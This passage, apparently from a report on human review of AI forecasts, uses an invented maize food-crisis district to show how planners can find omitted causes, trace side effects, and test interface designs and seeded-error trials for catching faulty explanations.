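| Who, and which branches were missing | "All other" with the full tree | "All other" with branches missing | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
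| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students in the first row should have raised "all other" by 39 percentage points, but they raised it by only 6. They gave the rest to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. A second study found the same pattern, and also that people who saw an incomplete tree thought the car less likely to fail at all. An explanation that leaves out a cause could therefore make the remaining causes look more important and the crisis look less likely.

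With the same branches missing, mechanics moved 41% of the missing share to "all other" and students moved 16%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, but the difference suggests that experience might help somewhat. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the difference may be due to chance.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Ambiguity could matter because readers may be unsure which branch a problem belongs to and put it under one that is still there. Credibility could matter because readers may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

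*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* proposes a different mechanism, in which people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. The starting share is 14% with seven categories and 25% with four, or 1.75 times as much. The first group of students gave "all other" 1.8 times the share it had in the full tree, which they could have done without thinking about ignition or mischief. The other students and the mechanics raised it about threefold or more, so equal starting shares can't fully explain the increase. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a related 2003 experiment, supported the effect but found that it depends on context more than expected.

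If the equal-shares account is right, adding items to a list has a drawback. A planner who reads ten possible side effects may give even the far-fetched ones some weight because they are on the list.

In some ways, omissions are harder to notice in a written explanation than in a fault tree. The students knew about cars, had an "all other" line for unlisted causes, and had read a warning that the list was incomplete, whereas the maize explanation has no such line or warning. However, a student who gave "all other" too small a share might still have named the ignition if asked what was missing.

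The experiments on written explanations by Önkal, Khanna, Palod, Marusich and their colleagues also didn't test whether a written causal chain helps a planner foresee an unintended consequence, so the case for using one this way rests on indirect evidence.

### Following every arrow out of the action

The free maize that the official plans to hand out from January to April comes to 1,000 tonnes a month, enough to give 80,000 people 12.5 kilograms each. An explanation of the plan might read:

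> Free maize will feed 80,000 people. Because they will buy less maize, its price will fall for other households. The number in crisis in January will drop from 120,000 to about 40,000.

All of this can be true, but the chain ends in January and the harm to farmers begins in April. To find it, the official has to start from the action instead of the forecast:

1. List everything the action changes directly, whether or not changing it is the aim.
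2. For each item, list what it changes in turn, with the sign and the delay.
3. Continue past the date of the forecast, until each path reaches something people care about or becomes too weak to matter.
4. If a path returns to an earlier factor, add a new copy of that factor with a later date.

The table follows one path, in which the rains return to normal, free maize lowers the April price by 15%, and farmers plant 0.4% less for every 1% the price falls. These figures are invented. The last two rows use the strengths from the district's original graph.

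| When | Link | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April, year 1 | Free maize → price farmers receive | 15% lower |
| November, year 1 | Price → area planted | 6% smaller |
| April, year 2 | Area planted → harvest | 6% smaller |
| After that harvest | Harvest → price | 9.6% higher |
| January, year 3 | Price → people in crisis | 19,200 more |

The aid still looks worthwhile, since it helps 80,000 people in the first January and harms about 19,000 two years later. But the official can now ask whether to finish the distribution in March, before the new crop reaches the market, a question the original explanation gave no reason to ask.

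The path is also a loop, because the higher price in year 2 encourages farmers to plant more. Each price change leads to an opposite change a year later that is 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 times as large. The price is 15% too low, then 9.6% too high, then 6.1% too low, so the disturbance fades. If farmers planted 0.7% less for every 1% fall in price, the multiplier would be 1.12, and each swing would be larger than the last.

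Other effects of the aid may do harm sooner. Traders who hear in September that free maize is coming may cancel their own deliveries. If they cancel 1,000 tonnes, the district gains a net 3,000 tonnes instead of 4,000, and it will run short of maize in the months before the aid arrives.

The number of paths grows quickly with their length. If three arrows lead out of every factor, each factor is the start of 81 four-step paths. Software can list them all, but an official working by hand might begin with the people who could change their behaviour because of the plan. Slovic and colleagues give the example of dams and levees, which make people feel safe enough to build on the flood plain. Floods become rarer, but each one does so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises. If levees prevent three floods out of four and each remaining flood does five times as much damage, the average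 loss rises by 25%.

### When the link was never in the graph

Tracing the arrows in a causal graph reveals only the effects that the graph already contains. The World Modelers programme aimed to expose unintended consequences this way, but if nobody has drawn the arrow from price to planting, a search of the graph will find no harm to farmers from the aid. The result looks the same as if someone had investigated the link and ruled it out.

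Long paths are especially fragile. The path in the table has five links, and losing any one of them hides the effect. Suppose a graph contains 80% of the real links, and each link is equally likely to be missing. The chance that all five are there is:

0.8⁵ = 0.33

A graph that good would still miss two out of three side effects that come through a causal chain this long. Real graphs are probably worse, judging by how many links the teams missed in DARPA's artificial societies.

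The kinds of effect that experts have overlooked before can suggest where to look. Slovic and colleagues list several, apart from the response to levees:

- **Side effects that nobody has considered.** Farmers and governments used the insecticide DDT widely before scientists had thought about its side effects.
- **Slow, cumulative effects.** People had long counted mining accidents as a cost of coal power, but were slow to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems.
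- **Shared weaknesses.** The nuclear plant at Browns Ferry in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems, and one fire damaged them all because their control cables ran close together.

For the maize district, the official might use the last of these to ask whether the aid convoy and the traders' lorries depend on the same bridge. The researchers compiled the list to explain why experts are overconfident, so it can suggest ideas but has not been tested as a checklist.

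Planners can also use past records to estimate how much a graph tends to miss, even when the records don't show what is missing. According to Slovic and colleagues, about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills, yet engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure for new dams. Such a rate includes failures from causes that nobody had listed. A relief agency could similarly record how many of its programmes did harm that the plan hadn't mentioned. If one in five did, planners would have reason to recheck any plan that lists no side effects.

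### Imagining that the plan has failed

One way to search beyond the graph is a premortem, in which a team assumes its plan has already failed and explains why. In *The Pre‐Mortem* (Klein, 2003), the leader announces that the plan has been a complete and embarrassing disaster, and the team members separately write down reasons for the failure. In the version Klein published in 2007, they take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have shared them all. The manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

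*The premortem*, a summary of research on the method, describes the evidence as thin. The best-known figure comes from Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), who found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. Klein's 2007 article reported this as a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify the reasons correctly, but the researchers hadn't assessed the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones could all be worthless.

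Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its drawbacks, or both its advantages and drawbacks. After the students suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Neither change shows that the students found the plan's real faults. Less confident planners are more willing to question any plan, good or bad, and the later rise could be false comfort from having fixed the problems that came to mind.

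Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came closer to measuring error detection. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which method each team had used, scored the risks for creativity and plausibility.

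The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both measures, and suggested more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at identifying serious risks that people had missed in the real project behind the scenario, which is the most useful result for planners. But the sample was small, with 101 people in at most 25 teams, and new equipment is an easier subject than a district where farmers and traders react to one another.

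A premortem can also focus on the wrong kind of failure. If the official asks colleagues to imagine that the aid has failed by January, they will probably think of late lorries and unfair distribution. To draw out the effect on planting, the official needs to ask a different question, such as "The maize reached everyone on time, and two years later we regret sending it. Why?" The experiments above didn't test this wording.

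### Asking for rival causes

For each link in a causal explanation, a planner can ask what else might have caused the effect. An explanation may leave out other possible causes even if it gives reasons for and against the forecast.

In the maize district, a trader might attribute the price rise to fuel costs instead of the poor harvest. The official needs to know which is the cause, because selling imported maize would help less if fuel costs explain much of the rise.

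The next step is to find something that one cause would predict and the other wouldn't. Suppose a neighbouring district had a normal harvest. If fuel is the main reason for the price rise, there is a 90% chance that maize is unusually expensive there too. If the local harvest is the main reason, the chance is only 20%. The official starts out 70% sure that it is the harvest, then learns that the neighbouring price is high:

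0.7 × 0.2 ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.34

One phone call to the next district lowers the official's probability that the harvest is the main cause from 70% to 34%, even though the explanation stated this link as a fact.

The fault-tree figures suggest that listing rival causes changes people's estimates but doesn't always improve them. Students attributed 43% of failures to the battery when three rival branches were missing from the tree, and 26% when those branches were shown. Mechanics who saw the full tree said 41%, so the students with the incomplete tree were closer to the experts on this branch. On the fuel system, those students were much further from the experts, at 31% compared with the mechanics' 10%. A rival cause therefore gives the planner something to test, and its weight should depend on the result.

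### Having someone else list the side effects

A second person can think of effects that the first one missed, provided the two don't think alike. Suppose each of three colleagues has a 30% chance of naming the effect on planting. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them names it is:

1 − 0.7³ = 66%

If they all think along the same lines, it stays close to 30%. Reading the explanation first could make them think alike, because it sets all three thinking about rain, harvest and price. The official would do better to describe only the planned action, collect the lists, and then compare them with the explanation. At least one colleague should know how farmers in the district make their living.

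A language model can write such a list in seconds, and its general knowledge could help by reminding a planner of what food aid usually does. In the hurricane study by Jeong and colleagues, links drawn from general knowledge were a problem because the models were supposed to work from documents. A model's list is less likely to include local facts, such as that one bridge carries all the district's maize.

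The forecast graphs that Chi and colleagues tested missed most of the key events, which is a reason for caution, although the models were forecasting news rather than the effects of policies. Neither study measured whether a model's list helps a planner.

Following up a long list also takes time. If a model lists 40 effects, four of them real, and each takes half a day to investigate, checking them all takes 20 working days. The official could start with the effects that would do the most harm and are easiest to check. Asking the same model for a second list is a weaker safeguard against omissions than asking a farmer, because the model may leave out the same effects again.

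### When the forecast itself does harm

Publishing a forecast can have unintended consequences. For *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 forecasting experts for 40 to 65 minutes each. The experts came from universities and organisations, in fields such as supply chains, public health and humanitarian work.

Many of the harms they describe come from inaccurate forecasts, such as aid sent to the wrong place or medicines that expire unused. But accurate forecasts can also do harm. If a forecast correctly predicts where displaced families will gather, armed groups could use it to attack them. A government that sees a forecast of protests may act early to suppress them.

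Some forecasts change the behaviour they predict. A recession forecast can be self-fulfilling if it leads households and businesses to cut their spending, which brings on the recession. An opinion poll can be self-defeating if the leading party's supporters decide they don't need to vote.

A self-fulfilling forecast can look perfectly accurate. Suppose that the price of maize would rise by 30% if nobody published a forecast. When traders read a prediction, they hold back stock to sell later, and every percentage point of predicted rise adds a quarter of a point to the actual one:

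actual rise = 30 + 0.25 × predicted rise

If the published forecast is 40%, the actual rise is 30 + 10 = 40%. The forecast is exactly right, but publishing it has raised the price by ten points. At the district's rate of 2,000 people per point, that puts another 20,000 people in crisis. Traders may instead respond to the forecast by bringing in maize from elsewhere. The price will then rise by less than it would have done, and a useful forecast may look wrong.

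In this case, publishing the written explanation could do more harm than publishing the number alone. A trader who reads that "the price will rise by 40% before January" has a reason to wait before selling, while "there will be 120,000 people in crisis" gives them little to act on. The official can trace the effects of publication as they would for any other action, by asking who will read the text and what those readers will do next.

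Rostami-Tabar and colleagues draw ten suggestions from the interviews, including thinking through what could go wrong before publishing, controlling who has access to a forecast, and asking the people who used it what happened. They didn't test any of the suggestions. Restricting access also has a drawback, because the farmers and small traders who never see the price forecast can't prepare for the prices it predicts.

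Their list of harms may also have gaps. The researchers and the language model that helped them sort the interviews both worked from a Microsoft framework with four types of technological harm, and they ended up with the same four types. Those types may cover forecasting well, but the sorting could also have fitted other harms into them, much as the students with the incomplete fault tree assigned most car trouble to the branches they had been given.

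## Presenting the explanation so that errors show

The person who designs the screen partly controls how much effort planners need to look up sources, trace side effects and test rival causes. The designer decides whether planners see the forecast before they have thought about the question themselves, whether the reasons appear as one paragraph or as separate steps, and what planners can do when they find a weak step. Researchers have tested several of these choices, but mostly with puzzles, photographs and factual questions rather than forecasts.

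### Asking for the planner's own judgement first

An official who sees "120,000 people" before thinking about the district may start from that figure and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The obvious remedy is to ask for the official's own estimate first, then show the forecast, and then the reasons. A large gap between the two numbers gives the official a reason to look more closely.

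Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early test of designs like this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right 75% of the time. In some versions, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In others, people had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

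When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient to remove 8% of the time if its suggestion appeared immediately, 27% with the forcing designs, and 49% with no AI. But over all the questions, accuracy was about the same with immediate suggestions (56%) and forcing designs (57%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these figures imply that the forcing designs lowered people's accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right.

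The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so deciding first may be no better than waiting 30 seconds. People found these designs more complex. The designs mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who also liked and trusted them less. By contrast, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations.

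*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people could tell whether two photographs showed the same man. An AI judged the same pairs and got 92.5% of them right. In one experiment, 80 people could ask for the AI's answer, but did so for only 27% of pairs. On the pairs the AI got right, they made more mistakes than when its answer was always shown, and their overall accuracy was no better.

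In another experiment, 86 people made their own decision and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They kept their wrong answer 41% of the time when the AI correctly contradicted them, and kept their right answer 84% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them. Kokje and colleagues conclude from their experiments that delaying advice can reduce overreliance, but that people then also reject more correct advice.

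However, people who see only advice they disagree with will reject more of the advice they see. The final decisions on all pairs, calculated here from the published percentages, look different.

| | AI's answer always visible | Own decision first, AI's answer only if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI answers that people went against | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Wrong AI answers that people ended up sharing | 28% | 38% |

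By this count, deciding first led people to reject fewer of the AI's correct answers but share more of its mistakes. On 26% of the pairs the AI got wrong, the person had already made the same mistake, so no warning appeared. A relief official and a forecasting system that rely on the same market reports could easily make the same mistake. The screen should therefore show the reasons even when the official's estimate matches the forecast.

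Showing the reasons only on request may not work well either. In a third face-matching experiment, people always saw the AI's answer and could ask to see its similarity rating for the two faces. They asked for the rating on only 13% of pairs, probably when they already doubted the answer, and were then less likely to follow the answer even if it was right. A similarity rating is much less informative than a causal chain, but planners might also ask for the reasons mainly to confirm a doubt.

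### Separate steps instead of a paragraph

A weak causal link can look just like a strong one in a smooth paragraph. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested other layouts by asking 125 university students to check AI-written solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four layouts, and nine of the ten contained an error added on purpose.

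| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of simplified computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Graph with arrows between steps | 85.6% | 85.2% |

A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% in the first column. The second column is better evidence, because finding the faulty step takes more than general suspicion. The graph wasn't significantly better than the other two new layouts. All three had colour-coding and a summary of the problem, so a builder may not need a graph to get most of the benefit. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little information about false alarms.

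*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a more balanced set of AI answers, 10 right and 5 wrong. The 204 participants answered each question, read the AI's reasoning, and could then change their answer. Some read the reasoning as organised text, and others saw the same reasoning as a graph of claims, supporting reasons and objections.

On hard logic puzzles, the graph reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 20 percentage points, but on easy ones it made no difference. On puzzles about patterns of shapes, it made people 19 points more likely to reject a right answer and 23 points less likely to correct a wrong one. On both kinds of puzzle, people were more satisfied with the layout that worked less well, so satisfaction is again a poor guide for a builder choosing a layout.

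A causal chain is more like a logic puzzle than a pattern of shapes, so it is reasonable to present it as separate steps. Where the evidence is a picture, such as a rainfall map, the builder should probably show the picture instead of redrawing it as boxes and arrows.

Changing the layout of an explanation doesn't give planners knowledge they lack. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to work out someone's profession from a short biography with an AI's help. About half also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. The highlights reduced overreliance on the AI when the profession was fairly obvious, but not when several professions were plausible.

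These results can be consistent with those of Wang and colleagues, because a patient reader can solve a hard logic puzzle by following the steps but can't resolve an ambiguous biography by rereading it. The link from harvest to price is more like the biography, because the official needs outside information to judge it, such as what happened after earlier poor harvests.

### Sources and contradictions

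In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether links to sources help people use such information. They gave each of 308 people eight difficult factual questions, from a pool of 12, with answers from an AI that was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The last column of the table shows sensitivity (d'), calculated from the published rates with the earlier formula.

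| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

(Two of the d' values are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more believable.)

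Showing sources alone led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources made people accept more right and wrong answers alike, and they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither sources nor an explanation. Links shown with a fluent explanation are therefore likely to protect people from wrong answers much less than links alone.

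Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them, though the people who opened one may have been more careful to begin with. Some participants said that having links made an answer more credible, which is a danger if the links are poor. The sources in this experiment were all real, relevant and mostly accurate.

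Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, though they didn't test it. A builder could also print the relevant sentence from each source next to the step it supports, so that the planner doesn't have to click.

Three of the wrong answers had explanations that contradicted themselves. One answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers didn't introduce the contradictions deliberately, and three questions are too few to rule out that other differences between the questions caused the gap.

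Builders should be careful with any step that polishes the text. Suppose one market report predicts that maize prices will rise by 40% and another predicts 15%. A language model asked for a clear paragraph may keep only the first figure. A planner reading it would then have one less reason to question the forecast, even though the forecast would be no more reliable.

### Uncertainty and the case against the forecast

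The builder could put a range on each link, stated as a number of people, because a single interval around the whole forecast doesn't show an official which link to investigate. A relief official can compare "between 100,000 and 140,000 people in crisis, depending on this link" directly with the agency's threshold of 100,000, but "between 1.2 and 2.0" would mean little to them.

None of the experiments tested ranges for individual links, so the case for them rests on reasoning. Some evidence suggests that one overall figure doesn't help much. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, telling people how confident the AI was made no significant difference to their decisions.

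The screen can also show the strongest case against the forecast. Palod and colleagues' small experiment on two-sided explanations gives some reason to try this. The case has to be specific, because "conditions may change" is true of every forecast and gives the planner no reason to query this one. The planner can check a claim like "Traders in the next district still have 3,000 tonnes of maize". But a language model can also argue fluently against a correct forecast, so this feature may cause false alarms.

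### Controls, queues and recorded overrides

A planner who doubts a link should be able to switch it off and see how the forecast changes. Suppose the official switches off the link from harvest to price, and the forecast drops from 120,000 to 40,000, the number for a normal January. This means the graph contains no other reason for maize to become more expensive, so the official can ask about fuel. If the graph already attributed half of the price rise to fuel, the forecast would drop only to 80,000.

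Both results describe only the graph, so neither is evidence about what drives the price in the district. The control also works only if the system calculates its forecast through the links. If the explanation is post-hoc, there is no link to switch off, and a builder should not imitate the control by having a language model guess a new number.

The evidence for such controls is mostly users' comments. *CogInstrument* (2026) reports that people who planned tasks with an AI found that a graph of their requirements exposed contradictions, such as a small budget combined with expensive tastes. One participant compared the graph to reins for steering the model. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which splitting data analysis into editable goals and assumptions made the results easier to check and correct. Neither study tested whether planners catch wrong forecasts.

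Planners with hundreds of forecasts also need to know which to review first. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) describes a review queue for forecasts of medicine sales. The queue moves a forecast up for reasons such as a wide interval, a recent run of errors or a possible stock shortage, and displays the reason. The reviewer can accept, adjust or escalate the forecast, or defer the decision.

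Every adjustment needs a new value, a reason, supporting evidence, a name and a time. The system keeps the original forecast, so the agency can later calculate whether the override helped:

value added = error of the original forecast − error of the adjusted forecast

If the system forecast 120,000, the official changed it to 90,000 and the true figure was 100,000, the override reduced the error by 20,000 − 10,000 = 10,000 people. (For a food crisis, the agency would first have to allow for the effect of its own aid.)

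No planner has used the queue, which is still only a design, and the prototype made its forecasts from invented sales data. Overriding a forecast takes more work than accepting it, which could discourage justified changes. Also asking planners for a one-line reason when they accept a forecast would make the effort more equal.

### Training planners on faulty explanations

A builder can also prepare planners by showing them wrong explanations. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tried this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. An AI gave advice and highlighted the words that had influenced it most. People judged ten reviews, went through training, then judged ten more. The AI was right on eight of the ten reviews in each set.

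The training used eight reviews. The AI's advice was wrong on four, and its highlights were unhelpful on four. People corrected the highlights, decided whether the advice was right, and then learned what they had missed. A control group judged the same number of reviews without any of this.

| People who had the training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 38% | 30% |
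| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

The training was meant to help people tell good advice from bad, but they rejected more correct advice and were no better at resisting wrong advice. Their accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount, but the changes in their reliance on advice generally weren't significant.

The drop in reliance was clearest among people who saw the AI's worst cases first. They switched to correct advice 43% of the time before training and 29% afterwards. He and colleagues warn against starting with a system's weaknesses, because a bad first impression may last. However, when they compared the groups directly, the order of the cases made no significant difference.

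The error rate in the training may have been a bigger problem. The AI was wrong on half of the training reviews but only a fifth of the others, so people could reasonably have concluded that it was less accurate than it was. Tiredness may also have contributed, since the session took 51 minutes on average.

An agency that trains planners on seeded errors should tell them it has added errors and give them the system's real error rate. It should also include enough sound explanations for planners to practise accepting them. These precautions follow from the likely causes of the failure, but nobody has shown that they fix it.

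### The food-crisis explanation in a checkable form

The original explanation for the invented maize district was one smooth paragraph that led from low rainfall to a poor harvest, a higher price and hunger. In the new version, the official first answers the question "How many people do you expect to be in crisis in January, and what is the main reason?" The screen then shows the forecast of 120,000 people, the 90% interval of 80,000 to 160,000, and these steps. The sources and ranges are invented.

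| Step | Status | Source | Forecast if only this step varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rainfall was 30% below average. | Happened | District rain gauges | Harvest already measured, so no change |
| 2. The harvest was 25% smaller than usual (range 22% to 28%). Low rainfall was the main cause. | Harvest measured; cause inferred | June harvest survey; 15 years of yield records | 110,000 to 130,000 |
| 3. The smaller harvest will raise the price of maize by 40% (range 30% to 50%). | Predicted | Two market reports and one trader | 100,000 to 140,000 |
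| 4. The higher price will add 80,000 people to the 40,000 in crisis in a normal January (range 70,000 to 90,000). | Predicted | One household survey | 110,000 to 130,000 |

Below the steps, the screen continues:

> Two facts count against this forecast. First, maize is also expensive in the next district, which had a normal harvest, so fuel costs may explain part of the price rise. If they do, importing maize would lower the price less than expected. Second, traders in that district still have 3,000 tonnes, which could reach this district before January. The forecast does not include wages that farm labourers may lose or the effects of food aid on farmers after January. The system calculated the number of people from the harvest survey, using steps 2 to 4, and did not use the rainfall figure. You can open a source, change a figure or switch off a link. You can also accept, adjust, defer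 or escalate the forecast, giving a reason.

Some of these changes have experimental support, though none of it comes from forecasts like this one.

| Change | Basis |
|---|---|
| Asking for the official's estimate first | Evidence, with mixed results |
| Separate steps | Evidence from maths and logic problems |
| A source for each step | Evidence from factual questions |
| The case against the forecast | Weak evidence from one small experiment |
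| Keeping conflicting evidence visible | Weak evidence from three contradictory explanations |
| Marking what has happened and what is predicted | Reasoning |
| A range for each step | Reasoning |
| Naming what the forecast leaves out | Reasoning |
| Stating how the system made the forecast | Reasoning |
| Changing figures and switching off links | Reasoning and users' comments |
| Recording a reason for each decision | Reasoning |

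Reading the original paragraph, the official might well have checked the rainfall first, because it is the easiest statement to check. In the new version, the official can see that correcting the rainfall figure wouldn't change the forecast, and that step 3 has the widest range and some of the weakest evidence. If there is time for only one check, the official should call the traders in the next district.

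## Running a trial before relying on the explanations

An agency or firm can test whether explanations help its own planners by giving them forecasts with known errors. The trial below is for the invented relief agency, but a firm ordering spare parts could follow the same steps.

### Choosing forecasts and adding errors

The organiser should start with past forecasts, because the agency already knows what happened next. Choosing them at random avoids filling the trial with memorable failures. The system should make each forecast again using only the information available at the time, and analysts should correct any real mistakes they find.

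Planners who recognise a case may remember how it ended, so the organiser can rename the district, shift the years and rescale the population, then test the disguise by asking two colleagues to guess where the case took place. The disguise also prevents planners from using local knowledge that might reveal a missing link in the explanation, so each case needs a short briefing on how people in the district earn their living.

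Each case includes a forecast and a proposed plan, and comes in two versions, one sound and one with a seeded error large enough to change the right decision. Half of the planners see one version and half see the other, so a case that happens to look suspicious affects the counts for both versions.

| Error | How to seed it | What is now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Count one town's households twice | The forecast is 120,000 people in crisis instead of 60,000 |
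| False fact | Enter a harvest 25% below normal when the survey found 10% | The forecast is 120,000 instead of 72,000 |
| False link | Blame the harvest for a price rise that was half due to fuel | Selling imported maize should leave 88,000 in crisis, but would leave 104,000 |
| Missing link | Leave out the wages that farm labourers will lose | The forecast is 95,000 instead of 110,000, below the agency's threshold |
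| Overlooked effect | Propose free maize until April without mentioning farmers | The plan should end in March |

After changing an input, the organiser should have the system write a new explanation. If only the number changed, planners could catch the error because the old explanation contradicted it, a clue they wouldn't get from a real explanation.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, seeded errors this way in forecasts of a household's electricity use. They lowered the recorded consumption in cold weeks and raised it in warm ones, then had language models explain the resulting forecasts. The explanations presented the false figures as sensible. Two language models acting as readers flagged 30% of the corrupted forecasts without an explanation but only 15% with one. They also accepted slightly more of the sound forecasts with an explanation, 98.3%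 compared with 95.0%. Sensitivity (d') was about 1.1 both times, so the explanations made the readers more likely to accept forecasts but no better at telling good ones from bad. People may react differently, so the agency needs planners in its trial.

### Four groups and an uninformative text

The trial needs at least four groups, all with the same data, briefing and time limit:

- **No forecast.** Planners see only the data and the proposed plan.
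- **Forecast alone.** Planners also see the predicted number.
- **Forecast with explanation.** Planners see the number and the written causal chain.
- **Forecast with uninformative text.** Planners see the number and a text of the same length that gives no clue to whether the forecast is right.

Planners in the first group have no forecast to query, so the organiser compares their final decisions with everyone else's. If they decide better than the group with explanations, the agency has a reason not to use the system at all.

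The fourth group separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having something to read. In another of Lukassen and colleagues' experiments, the language-model readers judged how large a forecast's error was. Their average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one written for a different week. Their accuracy was 45%, 48% and 46% respectively, and the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

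*The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022) reports that explanations that didn't match the AI's prediction increased trust as much as ones that did. But an explanation's content can matter. In a study of chess puzzles, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found that people did significantly better on tests after useful explanations than after uninformative ones.

For the maize forecast, the uninformative text could describe how rain gauges work, what the five phases of food insecurity mean and how long maize keeps in storage. It should have the same layout and tone as the real explanation. An explanation from another forecast would be too obvious, because planners would notice the wrong district. The organiser can test the uninformative text by showing it alone to a few colleagues, who should do no better than chance at guessing which forecasts contain errors.

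### Planners, time and pay

Feddersen recommends testing experienced managers who have had time to learn the system, and giving them realistic information and incentives. The organiser should randomly assign them to groups and try the materials on a few people first. If planners normally spend six minutes on a forecast and can open its sources, they should have the same time and access in the trial. Forty forecasts would then take four hours, best split over two days.

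Feddersen also points out that a participant who trusts the system completely and one who isn't paying attention both leave every forecast unchanged. Adding one absurd forecast, such as one with more people in crisis than live in the district, helps tell them apart. The organiser should decide beforehand what to do about anyone who accepts it.

Suppose each planner sees 30 sound forecasts and 10 with errors planted in them. If the agency paid a flat rate for each correct judgement, as Palod and colleagues did, a planner who accepted everything unread would earn 75% of the maximum. A better scheme gives each planner a starting sum, adds $3 for each error caught and deducts $1 for each false alarm. Accepting everything then earns nothing extra, and neither does querying everything, because 10 × $3 − 30 × $1 = 0.

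### Why a failed forecast may have been a good one

Even sound forecasts that give an 80% probability should fail one time in five, so a planner who accepted one that failed may have done nothing wrong. If the organiser of the trial plants an error in a forecast, they know the forecast was faulty when the planner read it.

Testing only the cases in which an extreme event happened also rewards forecasters who exaggerate, a problem that *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) describes, citing Lerch and colleagues (2017). Suppose 10 of 100 districts have a crisis. One forecaster gives every district a 10% chance of a crisis, and another gives every district 90%. In the 10 districts with a crisis, the first forecaster's Brier score is 81% and the second's is 1%, where lower is better. Over all 100 districts, their scores are 9% and 73%.

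The agency needs to plant errors in some forecasts to measure which errors planners catch, and to score planners' final estimates on many ordinary forecasts to measure whether those estimates improve. Testing only with planted errors could mislead, since planners might become good at spotting double-counted towns while the real forecasts are wrong for other reasons.

### Test cases from simulated worlds

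ForecastBench-Sim provides a way to find the right probability of an event. Lee and colleagues run a simulated world up to a certain point, write a report on its state, and then restart it from that point 1,000 times with different random events. If a disaster happens in 30 of the 1,000 runs, its probability was 3%, and a forecast of 20% was too high whether or not the disaster happened in any particular run. The worlds come from a city-building game, a strategy game about rival civilisations, and a model of how diseases spread.

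The simulations can also show the effects of an action. In the disease model, the researchers compared runs with and without a vaccination campaign. An agency could do the same with an aid plan in a simulated district. Any outcome that differs consistently between the two sets of runs is an effect of the plan, so the organiser can check which effects were overlooked. Real cases don't allow this check, because nobody sees what would have happened without the aid.

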